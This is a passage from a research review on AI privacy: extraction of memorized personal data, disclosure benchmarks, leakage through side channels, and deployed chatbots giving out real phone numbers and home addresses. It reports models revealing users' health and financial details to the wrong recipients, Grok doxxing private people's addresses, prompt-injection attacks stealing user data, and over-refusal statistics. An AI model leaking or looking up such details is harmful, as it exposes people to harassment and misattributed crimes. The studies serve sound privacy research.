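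In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) asked whether personal details a model learned from English pages can be extracted in other languages. They took English web passages from the Pile that led up to a Twitter handle, email address or phone number, and translated them into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They checked a sample of 600 translations and found none that had already been online. They tested three older English-centred models and two newer multilingual families, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

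All seven models produced personal details in all four languages. Multilingual models produced at most 91 percent as many Twitter handles from translated prompts as from the English originals, 69 percent as many email addresses and 29 percent as many phone numbers. For the English-centred models, the highest figures were 45, 17 and 4 percent, respectively. A developer who tests only in English could therefore miss that a detail can still be extracted with an Italian prompt.

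The exact content of the passage still mattered. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the English prompts in English, the models produced only about a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses. When they paraphrased the prompts in another language, the models produced about a tenth as many. Paraphrasing rearranges names and content that a faithful translation would keep in place.

### Leaks that may be guesses

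If a passage mentions Anna Schmidt and her employer's website, a model can often complete her email address without having seen it before. Huang and colleagues found evidence of this in 2022. When they gave GPT-Neo five examples and the company or provider an address belonged to, its accuracy rose to 37 percent. A simple program that filled in common patterns such as "firstname.lastname" reached 47 percent.

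Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, turned this concern into a measurement. For a target *s* and a prompt *p*, they calculate how much of the target already appears in the prompt:

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest string that } s \text{ and } p \text{ share}}{\text{length of } s}$$

If the target is the phone number 555-0142 and the prompt contains the fax number 555-0143, the two share six consecutive digits out of seven, so the score is 0.86. A correct completion is then weak evidence that the model memorized the number. The researchers adapt the formula slightly for emails and phone numbers, and count only successes that score below a chosen threshold.

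One study tested three multilingual models with up to 13 billion weights in 32 languages. Given the preceding text, the largest model completed 1.08 percent of email addresses and 0.23 percent of phone numbers. The study also scored how strongly the text hinted at each answer. For email addresses, the average score was 0.90 when the model succeeded and 0.50 when it failed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among items scoring below 0.5, recovery fell to nearly zero. When the hints were strong, the models also completed details from pages outside their training data, which they could not have memorized.

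Asking for a person's email address by name recovered even less. Across all prompts, the largest model recovered about 0.06 percent of email addresses, and most of those were Gmail addresses that closely resembled the person's name.

This is good evidence that hints inflate extraction rates, but the filter may also discard information the model did memorize. For example, a model may have memorized a phone number that resembles the fax number above it, and the test cannot distinguish this from a guess. The models were also weaker than many current ones and were trained on data other than the Pile, so a near-zero rate for them does not mean the rate is near zero for every model.

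One of the paper's results also casts some doubt on its conclusion that leakage without hints is negligible. When the researchers asked for lists of contact details without naming anyone, the largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. These were only about 0.3 percent of its output, some were general contact points such as a company's information desk, and some of the phone numbers may match by chance. But that is still a lot of phone numbers to dismiss without knowing whose they are.

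Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, make a broader objection. A model that can count from 1 to 1,000 has not necessarily memorized that sequence. They propose comparing how well a model predicts a string after training on it with the best it can do after training on everything except that string. If *L* is the prediction error with the string in the training data and *L\** the lowest error without it, the memorization score is

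$$\frac{L^* - L}{L^*}$$

An error of 2.0 without the string and 0.5 with it gives a score of 0.75. If the two errors are equal, the model has learned nothing specific to the string and the score is 0.

Retraining a large model for each string would cost too much, so Ghosh and colleagues used OLMo, a model trained on a different dataset, as a substitute. They gave it the openings of 10,000 strings that an earlier study had counted as memorized by a Pythia model. OLMo reproduced 52 percent of the strings with at least 90 percent accuracy. They conclude that tests based on recall overstate privacy risks, and that the examples they inspected held no sensitive personal information. Those examples were mostly repetitive code, lists of dates, licence notices and the like, although one included a programmer's name and email address in a software licence.

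The substitute is imperfect because both datasets come largely from the web, so OLMo may have memorized the same widely copied text. One example is a Bible passage, which no model could work out from general knowledge of English. If hundreds of websites copied Maria's bill, both models might memorize it, and the comparison would wrongly classify it as predictable.

### Which findings hold up

The effect of repetition holds despite both criticisms. A model that guesses from a pattern should do about as well on an address it saw once as on one it saw fifty times, apart from some advantage for common names, but recovery rose from 0.2 to 26.9 percent. General knowledge of language also doesn't explain why a model produces a particular Enron employee's phone number.

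The blank email headers also avoid the problem of hints, since they contained no names or digits. Makhlouf and colleagues concede that a model may have guessed some real addresses from Enron's standard format. With these headers, GPT-J also produced an average of 76 real phone numbers per 5,000 attempts. Numbers at one company often begin with the same digits, so chance may explain a few of these, but it probably doesn't explain the strong link with repetition.

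Huang and colleagues ran a control that also supports this. Their best name-only prompt recovered 1.24 percent of addresses in the training data, but only 0.19 percent of a matching set that was not. The drop after paraphrasing in the cross-lingual study suggests the same, though paraphrasing may have removed some hints along with the original wording.

The headline rates are unreliable as estimates of how many people are at risk. The 13.6 percent from Subramani and colleagues is the share of details that one model completed when given the text just before them, with hints included. This figure is least reliable for email addresses, which are easy to guess from names. It is still useful for comparing models given the same prompts.

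Studies that report little privacy risk and studies that report more both find that models are poor at producing a private person's contact details when given only a name. A stranger who asks "What does Maria Keller owe, and for what?" provides her name but none of the bill's wording, and the model may have seen the bill only once. On this evidence, the models in these studies would rarely answer correctly and might well invent an answer. But a low rate can still affect many people, since 0.2 percent of a million private addresses is 2,000.

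These experiments also cover a narrow range of models. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J are years old and much smaller than today's leading models. Researchers keep using them because developers of newer models rarely disclose their training data. Recall rises with size among the tested models, which is a reason for concern about larger ones. But developers now remove more duplicates and personal details from training data, and they train chatbots to refuse requests for personal details, so the trend may not hold for newer models.

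### Medical and financial records

Most of these studies test contact details because software can recognize an email address by its format and check it against the training data. A diagnosis has no fixed format, and an unpaid balance looks like any other sum of money. None of the extraction experiments described so far measures how often a general chatbot reveals a private person's diagnosis or unpaid balance.

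Models trained on patient records provide some evidence. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Lehman and colleagues tried to recover patients' names together with their conditions from BERT, an early language model, after training it on clinical notes. Their methods could not meaningfully connect the two. The result is reassuring about links between names and conditions, but BERT is far less capable than current models and was built to fill in missing words rather than write long answers.

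*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) reviews later work and concludes that clinical models can leak memorized content. But most tests assume an attacker who already has part of a patient's note, which would fit a dishonest hospital employee better than a stranger. Many also count any exact reproduction as a leak, although clinical notes are full of standard phrases, such as "patient denies chest pain," that reveal nothing about a particular patient. The paper therefore separates these phrases from text that does reveal something about a particular patient, and it also counts a disclosed diagnosis as a leak when the wording differs from the original.

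If a patient's record mentions type 2 diabetes, a model may correctly predict a prescription for metformin without having memorized it, because doctors so often prescribe that drug for the condition. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* recommends planting random strings in the training data, a check that researchers have long used on language models. Medical knowledge can't help a model guess a random string, so a model that outputs one must have memorized it.

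Fine-tuning on patient records may carry more risk than pretraining on the web, because developers often train on a small dataset several times, repeating even the records that occur in it only once. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) tests this risk with more than contact details. It uses medical and legal questions in which people mention things like their age, weight, drinking, medication and family history. Several of these details together might identify someone, even if no single one would.

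Some developers publish their own memorization tests. In its 2025 technical report on Gemma 3, a family of open models, Google says it sampled passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared its next 50 with the original. Google reports much less memorization than in its earlier models, and its detection software found no personal information in the memorized output. This is encouraging for ordinary text, but at the rate in the Japanese corpus, a random sample of 10,000 documents would include only about five with a sensitive record, too few to show how often a model would reproduce one.

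## How models handle personal information in the conversation

Extraction experiments have to establish what a model saw in training and whether it could have guessed the answer. Tests on supplied records largely avoid both problems, because the tester makes up the record and puts it in the context. The tester can then focus on what the model does with the information.

### How a disclosure test works

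The tester gives the model a task, a recipient and a made-up person's file or profile, having decided beforehand which details belong in a message to that recipient. The model writes the message, and a grader, usually another language model, checks which details appear in it.

Maria Keller's profile might contain her hospital bill, salary and lease, and the model's task might be to write a letter asking her landlord for a later rent date. The letter should include the proposed date but not her diagnosis. Whether it should mention her $4,310 debt is arguable, so a careful tester would leave that detail out of the score. A test has to count both details that are wrongly included and details that are wrongly omitted, because a model that wrote nothing would pass a test that only counted disclosures.

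Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, built an early test called ConfAIde, which has four tiers of increasing difficulty.

| Tier | Material | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten types of information, such as health or social security numbers | Rate how sensitive people would consider each |
| 2 | 98 short descriptions of who collects information and why | Rate how well each meets people's expectations |
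| 3 | 270 stories in which one person confides in another | Write what the confidant tells a third person who might benefit from the secret |
| 4 | 20 meeting transcripts with a secret about a latecomer and some news for everyone | Write a summary for all and a task list for the latecomer |

The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's fell from 0.8 in the first tier to 0.1 by the third. In the third tier, GPT-4 revealed the secret 22 percent of the time and ChatGPT 93 percent. In the fourth, the rates were 39 and 57 percent, although the prompts told the models to preserve privacy. The fourth tier had a small sample of twenty transcripts, and its grader looked only for exact strings, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

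Those models are long out of date, but the same gap between how models rate secrets and whether they keep them appeared in PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark of 493 scenarios in which an agent is partway through a task. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's answers to questions about privacy in PrivacyLens did not reliably predict what it disclosed when it carried out instructions.

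### A hundred details and many recipients

ConfAIde's hardest tier has one secret and one piece of public news, but an assistant with saved memories has far more to sort through. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten synthetic users with an average of 147 personal details each, in nine areas such as health, finance, housing and legal trouble. Each user had about 46 tasks, such as applying to a bank for a loan or describing symptoms to emergency room staff. For a typical task, about 7 details were necessary to share and 84 were inappropriate to share.

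GPT-5 labelled every pair of detail and task ten times in each of three roles taken from well-known privacy surveys: someone who guards privacy closely, a pragmatist, and someone unconcerned about privacy. The researchers scored a pair only if all 30 labels agreed, which removed arguable cases like Maria's debt. The remaining violations are therefore hard to excuse, although unanimous labels from a model are still the kind of substitute for real norms that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticize.

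The main measure counts a detail as violated if it appears even once where it should not. Let *A* be the details that at least one task should withhold, and *T<sub>a</sub>* the tasks that should withhold detail *a*. The model writes *n* messages for each task, and *R* is 1 if a message *y* states the detail and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{Violation@}n = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\ \max_{t \in T_a,\ i \le n} R(y_{t,i},\, a)$$

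Completeness is the average share of necessary details that a message includes. With five messages per task, the results were:

| Model | Details violated at least once | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
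| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The 69 percent is a share of details, not of messages. Over more than 200 messages per user, 69 percent of the details that Qwen should sometimes have withheld reached at least one wrong recipient. The grader counted a detail only if a message stated its full value, so the figure excludes hints.

GPT-4o revealed the fewest details that it should have withheld, but it also left out the largest number of necessary details. This suggests a trade-off, though not a strict one, since GPT-5 did better than o3, Gemini and Mistral on both measures.

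Models usually found the right area of a person's life but often chose the wrong details within it. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it included 82 percent of the necessary financial details but also revealed 14 percent of the unnecessary ones. In some of the paper's examples, the messages included details from a different area of the user's life. One message to the financial aid office mentioned a higher dose of blood pressure medication, and another to the human resources department included the case number of the user's divorce.

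### Why leaks accumulate

GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1 percent after one task, 9.6 percent after 40 tasks, and 25.1 percent when the researchers ran each prompt five times. The rate rises partly by definition, because a leaked detail stays in the count and each new message is another chance for a leak. If a detail has a 1 percent chance of appearing in each message where it does not belong, the chance of at least one leak in 40 messages is $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or about 33 percent. This definition fits the harm, because a landlord who has read about a diagnosis still knows about it even if later messages leave it out.

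Repeating a prompt can expose more details because a model chooses its words partly at random, and GPT-5 leaked different details in response to identical prompts. If every detail were equally likely to leak on every run, five runs would have raised the leak rate from 9.6 percent to about 40 percent. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that some details leak repeatedly while many others rarely do.

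A user who confides more in an assistant with memory increases the risk of violations without getting better letters. When Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary details fixed and gradually added inappropriate ones, GPT-5's violations rose steadily and its completeness stayed the same.

The researchers also tested whether telling GPT-5 to be discreet would help, using three further prompts that ranged from one that stressed including everything necessary to one that demanded the absolute minimum. Stricter wording reduced both violations and completeness, because the messages became less detailed overall. The paper describes this as sharing everything or nothing. A likely reason is that such instructions set a general level of caution without telling the model which facts a loan officer needs.

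Increasing model size within the Qwen-3 family helped only up to a point. Letting a model reason before answering was more promising because it reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness.

*Beyond Disclosure* suggests changing the memory system instead, so that it stores the conditions under which a user shared something and enforces them later, rather than simply retrieving whatever seems relevant to the topic. The system would store Maria's diagnosis with a note that she mentioned it to get health advice.

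### Information about other people

A user's files and memories also contain other people's private information. Hussain and colleagues wrote 97 scenarios about data that concerns several people, such as group photos, shared calendars and contact lists. They asked eight open models nine questions about each scenario, including who was involved, whether the data belonged to more than one person, and whether sharing it would be appropriate.

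Six of the eight models recognized shared data more than 90 percent of the time. They were worse at identifying the other people affected, and only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion weights, did so correctly in about 80 percent of cases. The two largest Qwen models scored 91 to 96 percent on judging whether sharing was appropriate, but five of the eight models scored below about 77 percent.

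The high scores call for some caution. Every scenario describes a violation, so a model that objected to all sharing would get full marks on appropriateness. The test also measures only the model's judgements, not its actions. The scores for identifying people are more informative, because a model that overlooks the father in his daughter's message cannot consider his interests.

Assistants that serve several people at once can also leak one user's information to another. *PiSAs* (2026) compares ways of organizing these assistants' memory. Adding a store shared by all users' agents, alongside their private memories, raised completeness from 58.9 to 65.5 percent and halved the number of messages between agents. But it also raised the rate at which information was exposed to people who should not see it from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. With private memories alone, the rate was 10.1 percent. Instructions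 to respect privacy did not eliminate the leak, so a clinic would do better to keep its patients' records separate than to ask the model to be careful with a shared store.

### Facts that nobody stated

Most disclosure tests check only for facts stated in the profile, so they would miss a diagnosis that a model infers from Maria's billing code.

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark of secrets that can be inferred only by combining several conversations. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and the code used to book it in another. Later, a public directory entry shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. When the user then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant does not need to mention counselling.

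The benchmark has 288 such cases. Yang and colleagues had a nine-billion-weight Qwen model answer each request three times, and counted a secret as disclosed if at least two answers linked the user to the service, place and date. The model disclosed 22.9 percent of the secrets when the full history was in the context, and 5.9 to 13.9 percent when one of six memory systems chose what to put there.

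The lower rates do not show that memory systems protect people. The system with the lowest rate gave the model all three facts in only 60 percent of runs, so its rate was low partly because facts were missing. Every system also produced some disclosures that did not occur when the model had the full history.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed the names and reference codes that linked records to one another but left the service, place and date visible. With the complete history, the disclosure rate fell from 25.6 to 8.7 percent. A filter that checks each saved memory for sensitive words would therefore miss much of the risk, because that risk comes from the links between records. The model completed no more than about a fifth of the tasks under any memory system, so the rates for a more capable assistant could be quite different.

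Language models can also infer personal attributes from ordinary writing supplied in the conversation, as they did in a 2024 study by Staab and others, cited by Yang and colleagues. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment on evasive replies, the model that guessed users' secrets earned one point for an exact guess and half a point for the right category. Its average score was between 0.15 and 0.41 when the drafting model made no effort to hide anything, and between 0.09 and 0.22 when the draft left the secret out.

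Some of those guesses probably came from the situation itself. A landlord whose tenant asks for more time can suspect money trouble whatever the letter contains, so careful wording offers limited protection when the request itself reveals the reason. Differences between scenarios accounted for 98.4 percent of the variation in the study's combined score for privacy and usefulness, and the choice of strategy for only 1 percent.

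A reply can even reveal a fact through patterns that no reader would notice. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* describes a test in which eight commercial models had a secret number in their context and an instruction to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then trained separate programs to recover it from each model's replies to harmless requests. The programs recovered a four-digit number exactly in 82 percent of cases for Claude Opus 4.6, but did no better than chance for GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast.

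The researchers attribute the effect to the model avoiding the protected value, which leaves a noticeable gap. The leak from Claude Opus 4.6 was much worse with a long confidentiality policy than with a one-line instruction. In a separate test with instructions planted by an attacker, the researchers recovered a complete Social Security number in about three quarters of trials from a simulated assistant running on the same model.

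Ordinary personal facts were harder to recover. Using CIMemories profiles, the researchers tried to infer from Claude Opus 4.6's routine messages whether its context contained a fact such as a health condition. Their program flagged 64 percent of the cases where the fact was present and about 32 percent of those where it was absent, an advantage of 0.319 over chance. A model that read the text for leaks had an advantage of 0.058. Someone who receives a single email from Maria's assistant is unlikely to be able to make this inference, because the method requires studying many outputs of the same model. But graders who only read the text will underestimate what a determined observer could learn.

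Attackers can also hide instructions in web pages that an assistant retrieves. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes research assistants that browsed such pages with a simulated user's name, email address and employee number in their context. In the simpler of two tests, the first attack attempt succeeded in 0.5 percent of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 27.1 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures combine four attack goals, only one of which was stealing the user's data.

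### Norms inside the model

A model might disclose too much because it cannot distinguish appropriate from inappropriate sharing, or because it makes the distinction internally but does not act on it. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) looked for evidence of this internal distinction in four open models with seven to eight billion weights. They wrote pairs of scenarios that had the same person and secret but differed in the recipient and the condition for sharing. They then fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to the values each model computes while reading the scenarios.

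The researchers report that the probe separated appropriate from inappropriate sharing almost perfectly on their own scenarios. On the second tier of ConfAIde, it scored up to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet when Llama-3.1-8B played a character in 200 scenes, it disclosed private information in 42.5 percent of them. Only 100 of the scenes called for secrecy, so the model presumably disclosed private information in about 85 of those.

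A probe can detect a pattern that plays no part in the model's behaviour, so this result alone does not prove that the model makes a judgement it fails to use. The second half of the study is better evidence. The researchers extracted internal directions for the type of information, the recipient and the transmission principle, and adding all three to the model's activations while it wrote reduced disclosure from 42.5 to 5 percent. Adding only one direction increased disclosure, which fits Nissenbaum's claim that no single feature determines whether sharing is appropriate. However, all four models are small, and the gap between what a probe can detect and what a model does may be narrower in larger ones.

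Later training can also remove whatever discretion a model has. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five OpenAI models and one Llama model on 3,000 made-up office tasks, such as scheduling and finding documents. In one version of the data, the assistant asked before using emails or files from elsewhere, while in the other it used whatever seemed relevant without asking. Neither version contained a privacy violation.

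After training on the second version, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 70 percent on PrivacyLens and 15 percent on CIMemories, relative to its starting level. After training on the first version, it changed by less than 1.5 percent. The large drop is perhaps less surprising than the description "harmless" makes it sound, because the second version taught the models to use personal information without permission, and they did the same in settings where it was wrong.

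Results with existing datasets are more worrying for ordinary developers. Fine-tuning two of the models on conversations about emotional situations reduced their PrivacyLens accuracy by 20 to 24 percent, and customer support conversations reduced it by 17 to 19 percent. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems had almost no effect. The models trained on conversations kept their scores on a common-sense test, and their scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2 percent. A clinic that fine-tunes a model to be warm with patients could therefore make it less discreet without the usual tests showing it.

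### Training for discretion, and its cost

Training can also make models more discreet. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. Training on only about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure on the PrivacyLens benchmark while preserving usefulness.

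*It Takes Two* (2026) compares a method of this kind, CI-RL, with a new one called SELFCI. CI-RL's reward is the share of necessary details in the answer minus the share of forbidden ones. The paper argues that this single number is too coarse because it does not show which detail was the problem. In SELFCI, the model first explains why each necessary detail belongs in the answer and why each forbidden one does not. One copy of the model is then given the first set of explanations, and another copy is given the second. Training moves the original model towards answers that both copies would be likely to produce.

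The researchers also give a definition of ideal behaviour. Let *A* be the details that the task allows, *D* the details it does not, *T* the task, and π the probability that the model writes answer *y*. Then

$$\pi(y \mid A, D, T) = \pi(y \mid A, T)$$

The equation means that the model should complete the task and write exactly as it would if the forbidden details were absent. This would also stop the programs that recover secrets from harmless replies, because the replies would contain no trace of *D*. But training directly towards the equation made the models much less useful, because removing the forbidden details does not teach a model how to use the allowed ones.

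Three of the seven models in the study illustrate the range of results on a test with synthetic users:

| Model | Training | Withheld forbidden details | Included necessary details | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 35% | 68% | 23% |
| | CI-RL | 74% | 61% | 43% |
| | SELFCI | 84% | 62% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 65% | 53% | 35% |
| | CI-RL | 83% | 78% | 64% |
| | SELFCI | 82% | 81% | 66% |
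| Olmo-3-7B-Think | None | 44% | 68% | 27% |
| | CI-RL | 58% | 59% | 30% |
| | SELFCI | 78% | 59% | 44% |

SELFCI training made all seven models better at including necessary details while withholding inappropriate ones in the same response. However, four of the seven became less likely to include the necessary details, by 2 to 10 percentage points. On CIMemories, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model improperly revealed about 26 percent of details after 48 tasks without the training, 21 percent with CI-RL and under 5 percent with SELFCI. The training examples had labels for every detail, which real conversations lack.

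*PrivAct* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of models in which one drafts a reply, a second checks it and a third revises it. A helpful reply earns a positive reward only if it leaks nothing, and the penalty for a leak grows with how helpful the reply is. This is meant to stop a model from accepting a small leak to give a better answer. The training reduced leakage by up to 12.32 percent while keeping replies about as helpful.

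Independent tests of these methods have shown more modest results. Yang and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained for contextual integrity. It disclosed fewer of the MemJoin secrets than the original model but still disclosed some, and it completed fewer of the tasks that depended on content from memory.

They also tested measures that require no training, using the memory system with the highest disclosure rate. A privacy instruction lowered the rate only from 13.9 to 13.2 percent. Masking personal details before the model saw them reduced it to zero, but task completion dropped from 20 to 5 percent and refusals rose from 7 to 27 percent. A second model that deleted forbidden passages from the finished answer also reduced disclosure to zero, and completion rose to 28 percent. Most of that gain came from tasks where success partly depended on leaving out private details.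 The second model also had a description of what each task permitted, which a real assistant would have to work out.

### Refusing to help with the user's own papers

The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request. Recent models rarely do this on OR-Bench, a general test that is not specific to personal records. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives rates for five models, ranging from 2.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 8.0 percent for Muse Spark 1.0. Rates vary a great deal with the setting. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 3.3 percent of OR-Bench requests but 37.5 percent of the harmless tasks in a test of agents.

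CIMemories has more specific evidence, since its users want help with their own medical and financial affairs. GPT-5 included 90 percent of the necessary health details when it wrote an appeal to a health insurer, and 71 percent when it wrote for emergency room staff. In loan applications, it included only 20 percent of the necessary financial details. The model didn't refuse to help in these cases, but a missing symptom or income figure can hurt the user as much as an unhelpful reply, and may be easier to overlook because the letter looks finished.

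In MemJoin, the Qwen model declined all or part of 6 to 10 percent of ordinary requests when retrieved memories were in the context. Caution about privacy may not explain all of these refusals, because the model declined in 53 percent of answers when it had no history to work from. The increase after masking is more clearly a drawback of privacy protection, since the requests were the same and only the personal details had been removed.

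The role-playing test by Wang and colleagues also penalized a model for withholding information when sharing it was appropriate. Llama-3.1-8B followed the norm in 57.5 percent of scenes and leaked information in the other 42.5 percent, so none of its failures came from too much caution.

In most of these tests, the model writes to someone other than the user or plays a character who does. So a model could do well on nearly all of them and still refuse to explain Maria's billing code to her.

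## Disclosures by deployed chatbots and how to trace their source

In a disclosure test, the tester knows where every personal detail came from. But when a chatbot in public use gives a stranger somebody's phone number, the model may have recalled it from its weights, found it on a web page, or made it up. Usually neither the stranger nor the person who gets the call can tell which.

### Calls meant for somebody else

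On May 13, 2026, Eileen Guo published an article in MIT Technology Review about chatbots giving out real phone numbers. According to *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026), the article describes people inundated with calls meant for someone else, including a software developer in Israel who began to get customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. The article also covers research by Yael Eiger, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, with Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, on how people can use chatbots to find personal information about individuals. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, 2026) describes this research as ongoing and gives no results.

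According to Novak, the assumption behind such reports is that the numbers come from training data, but the calls alone can't establish that. *‘AI gave me your number’* (Cuthbertson, 2026) describes a Reddit user who got calls for over a month from strangers looking for a lawyer, a locksmith or a product designer, all of whom had the number from "Google's AI". Cuthbertson suggests that the model was using the number as a placeholder, in which case it would have invented a number that happens to belong to someone.

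A Spanish case is better documented. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), published in El País on November 20, describes what happened to a 39-year-old engineer. In August a woman sent him a WhatsApp message demanding a refund from an online pharmacy. When he explained that he was a private individual, she sent a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's faster models, gave his number as the pharmacy's. Other people wrote or called about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes and a car wash. By the end of October he had received at least eight such messages and calls. Where he could confirm the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash, but a Russian cook looking for work had got his number from ChatGPT, which gave it as a restaurant's.

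The privacy of people who wrote to the engineer also suffered. One woman asked him the price of a laser treatment for menopause symptoms, and her message arrived with her name and photograph. She had good reason to think she was writing to a clinic.

Each of the three explanations has some support. *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) reports that the engineer, who has had the number since 2021, suspects that a company had it before him. *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (Rueda, 2026) favours the stored-record explanation, in which an old advertisement or directory put the number near a word like "pharmacy" and the model learned the association. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the assistants retrieve the number from web pages that link it to businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Universitat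 Politècnica de València, thinks a model may have generated the number without any such record. Google also suggested that the number was invented, and an ordinary web search for it found nothing.

An old listing could explain calls for one business, but is unlikely to explain calls for a pharmacy, a clinic, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. The variety makes more sense if the models invented the number, but they would have had to invent the same one repeatedly. If a model chose evenly among 100 million mobile numbers, the chance that a second invented number matched the first would be one in 100 million, but models don't choose evenly. Qué!'s *La IA siempre inventa los mismos nombres falsos* (2026) reports that chatbots repeatedly invent the same people, such as "Elena Vaquez" and "Marcus Chen". A model is less likely to repeat an invented nine-digit number than an invented name, unless the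 number has a simple pattern such as consecutive digits.

The ChatGPT answer weakens the case for invention, since two companies' models would have had to invent the same number. A shared source, such as a page that has since disappeared, would explain the match more easily. But that is a single answer, and invention still seems the most likely explanation for most of the calls. The failed search supports invention only slightly, because a number could also be in a document that few searches would find.

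### Old documents and home addresses

Novak found such a document by asking five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave a former address and a number that he had used for many years but no longer has, and warned that it couldn't verify whether the number was current. Both details appear in a PDF of a freedom of information request that he sent to the Federal Trade Commission in 2016, and he believes ChatGPT took them from there. That points to retrieval, though the PDF may also have been in the training data. When he asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak.

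The other four chatbots refused to give his phone number, though Perplexity provided his username on Signal, a messaging app, and Gemini offered email addresses he had published himself. When he gave Gemini a phone number and asked whose it was, it correctly named him. The answer did no harm because he hands out that number freely. However, a filter that only removes phone numbers from answers would miss this kind of disclosure.

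Home addresses are more dangerous. In *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Harrison Dupré describes a test of xAI's chatbot Grok with the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave current home addresses for ten of them, former addresses for seven and work addresses for four. In about a dozen cases it returned details of other people, often with similar names. It frequently added unrequested phone numbers, email addresses and relatives, and it refused outright only once. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests. xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

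The evidence for retrieval is strong here. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, notes that the test's screenshots show a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, as the source of at least some of the addresses. It would also be hard for a model to invent a correct address along with the names of the person's children. Extraction experiments give little reason to think that a model could recall so many private addresses from names alone.

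Sherman then asked chatbots from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for "someone's home address", and all four refused. This was an easy test, because the question named nobody and there was no record to withhold. A chatbot that won't look up an address may still tell a user where to find it. When Sherman asked where else to look, Gemini listed particular people-search sites. ChatGPT at first described only types of sources, but named ten data brokers when asked.

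A model sometimes attributes a real record to the wrong person. Fabbretti (2026), in *La IA de Google acusó a un médico de un delito*, reports that Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in prose, described a German doctor as having sexually harassed his secretary, lost his job and received a suspended prison sentence. Someone else had committed the offence. A German court held Google responsible for the answer. If the offence came from a web page and the model added the connection to the doctor, the answer was partly retrieved and partly invented.

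### The same harm but different remedies

The Spanish engineer gets the same calls whether a model memorized his number, retrieved it or made it up. If a chatbot gives a stalker a wrong address, the danger mostly shifts from the intended victim to whoever lives there. But a company that misjudges the cause of a disclosure may work on a remedy that does nothing.

| Explanation | What would confirm it | What would fix it |
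|---|---|---|
| Stored | The model gives the detail with web search off, and the training data contains it | Changing the weights, or blocking the detail in answers |
| Retrieved | The company's log shows a search that returned a page with the detail | Removing or correcting the page, or excluding it from the search tool |
| Invented | The model gives the detail with web search off, and the training data does not contain it | Blocking the detail, or training the model to look up contact details or admit that it has none |

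A user can sometimes turn off web search and ask again. If the number still appears, it probably did not come from retrieval, but only someone with access to the training data can tell whether the model learned it in training or invented it. If the model invented the number, there is no source page for the engineer to get taken down.

Blocking the exact number in answers would work in all three cases, so it makes sense as a first step while the company investigates. The block has to catch different spacings and country codes. It protects the person only in that company's products, so the engineer would need to make separate requests to Google and OpenAI.

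Google told Cuthbertson that it has safeguards against personal content in its AI search features and tools for requesting its removal. It acts when it has enough information to verify that the content appeared and violates its policies. Victims find it hard to provide that information because the chatbot gave the answer to somebody else. The engineer had evidence only because a caller sent him a screenshot. The Reddit user had asked Google to block the number but received no reply. In Europe, victims also have the right to have their personal data corrected and to object to its use.

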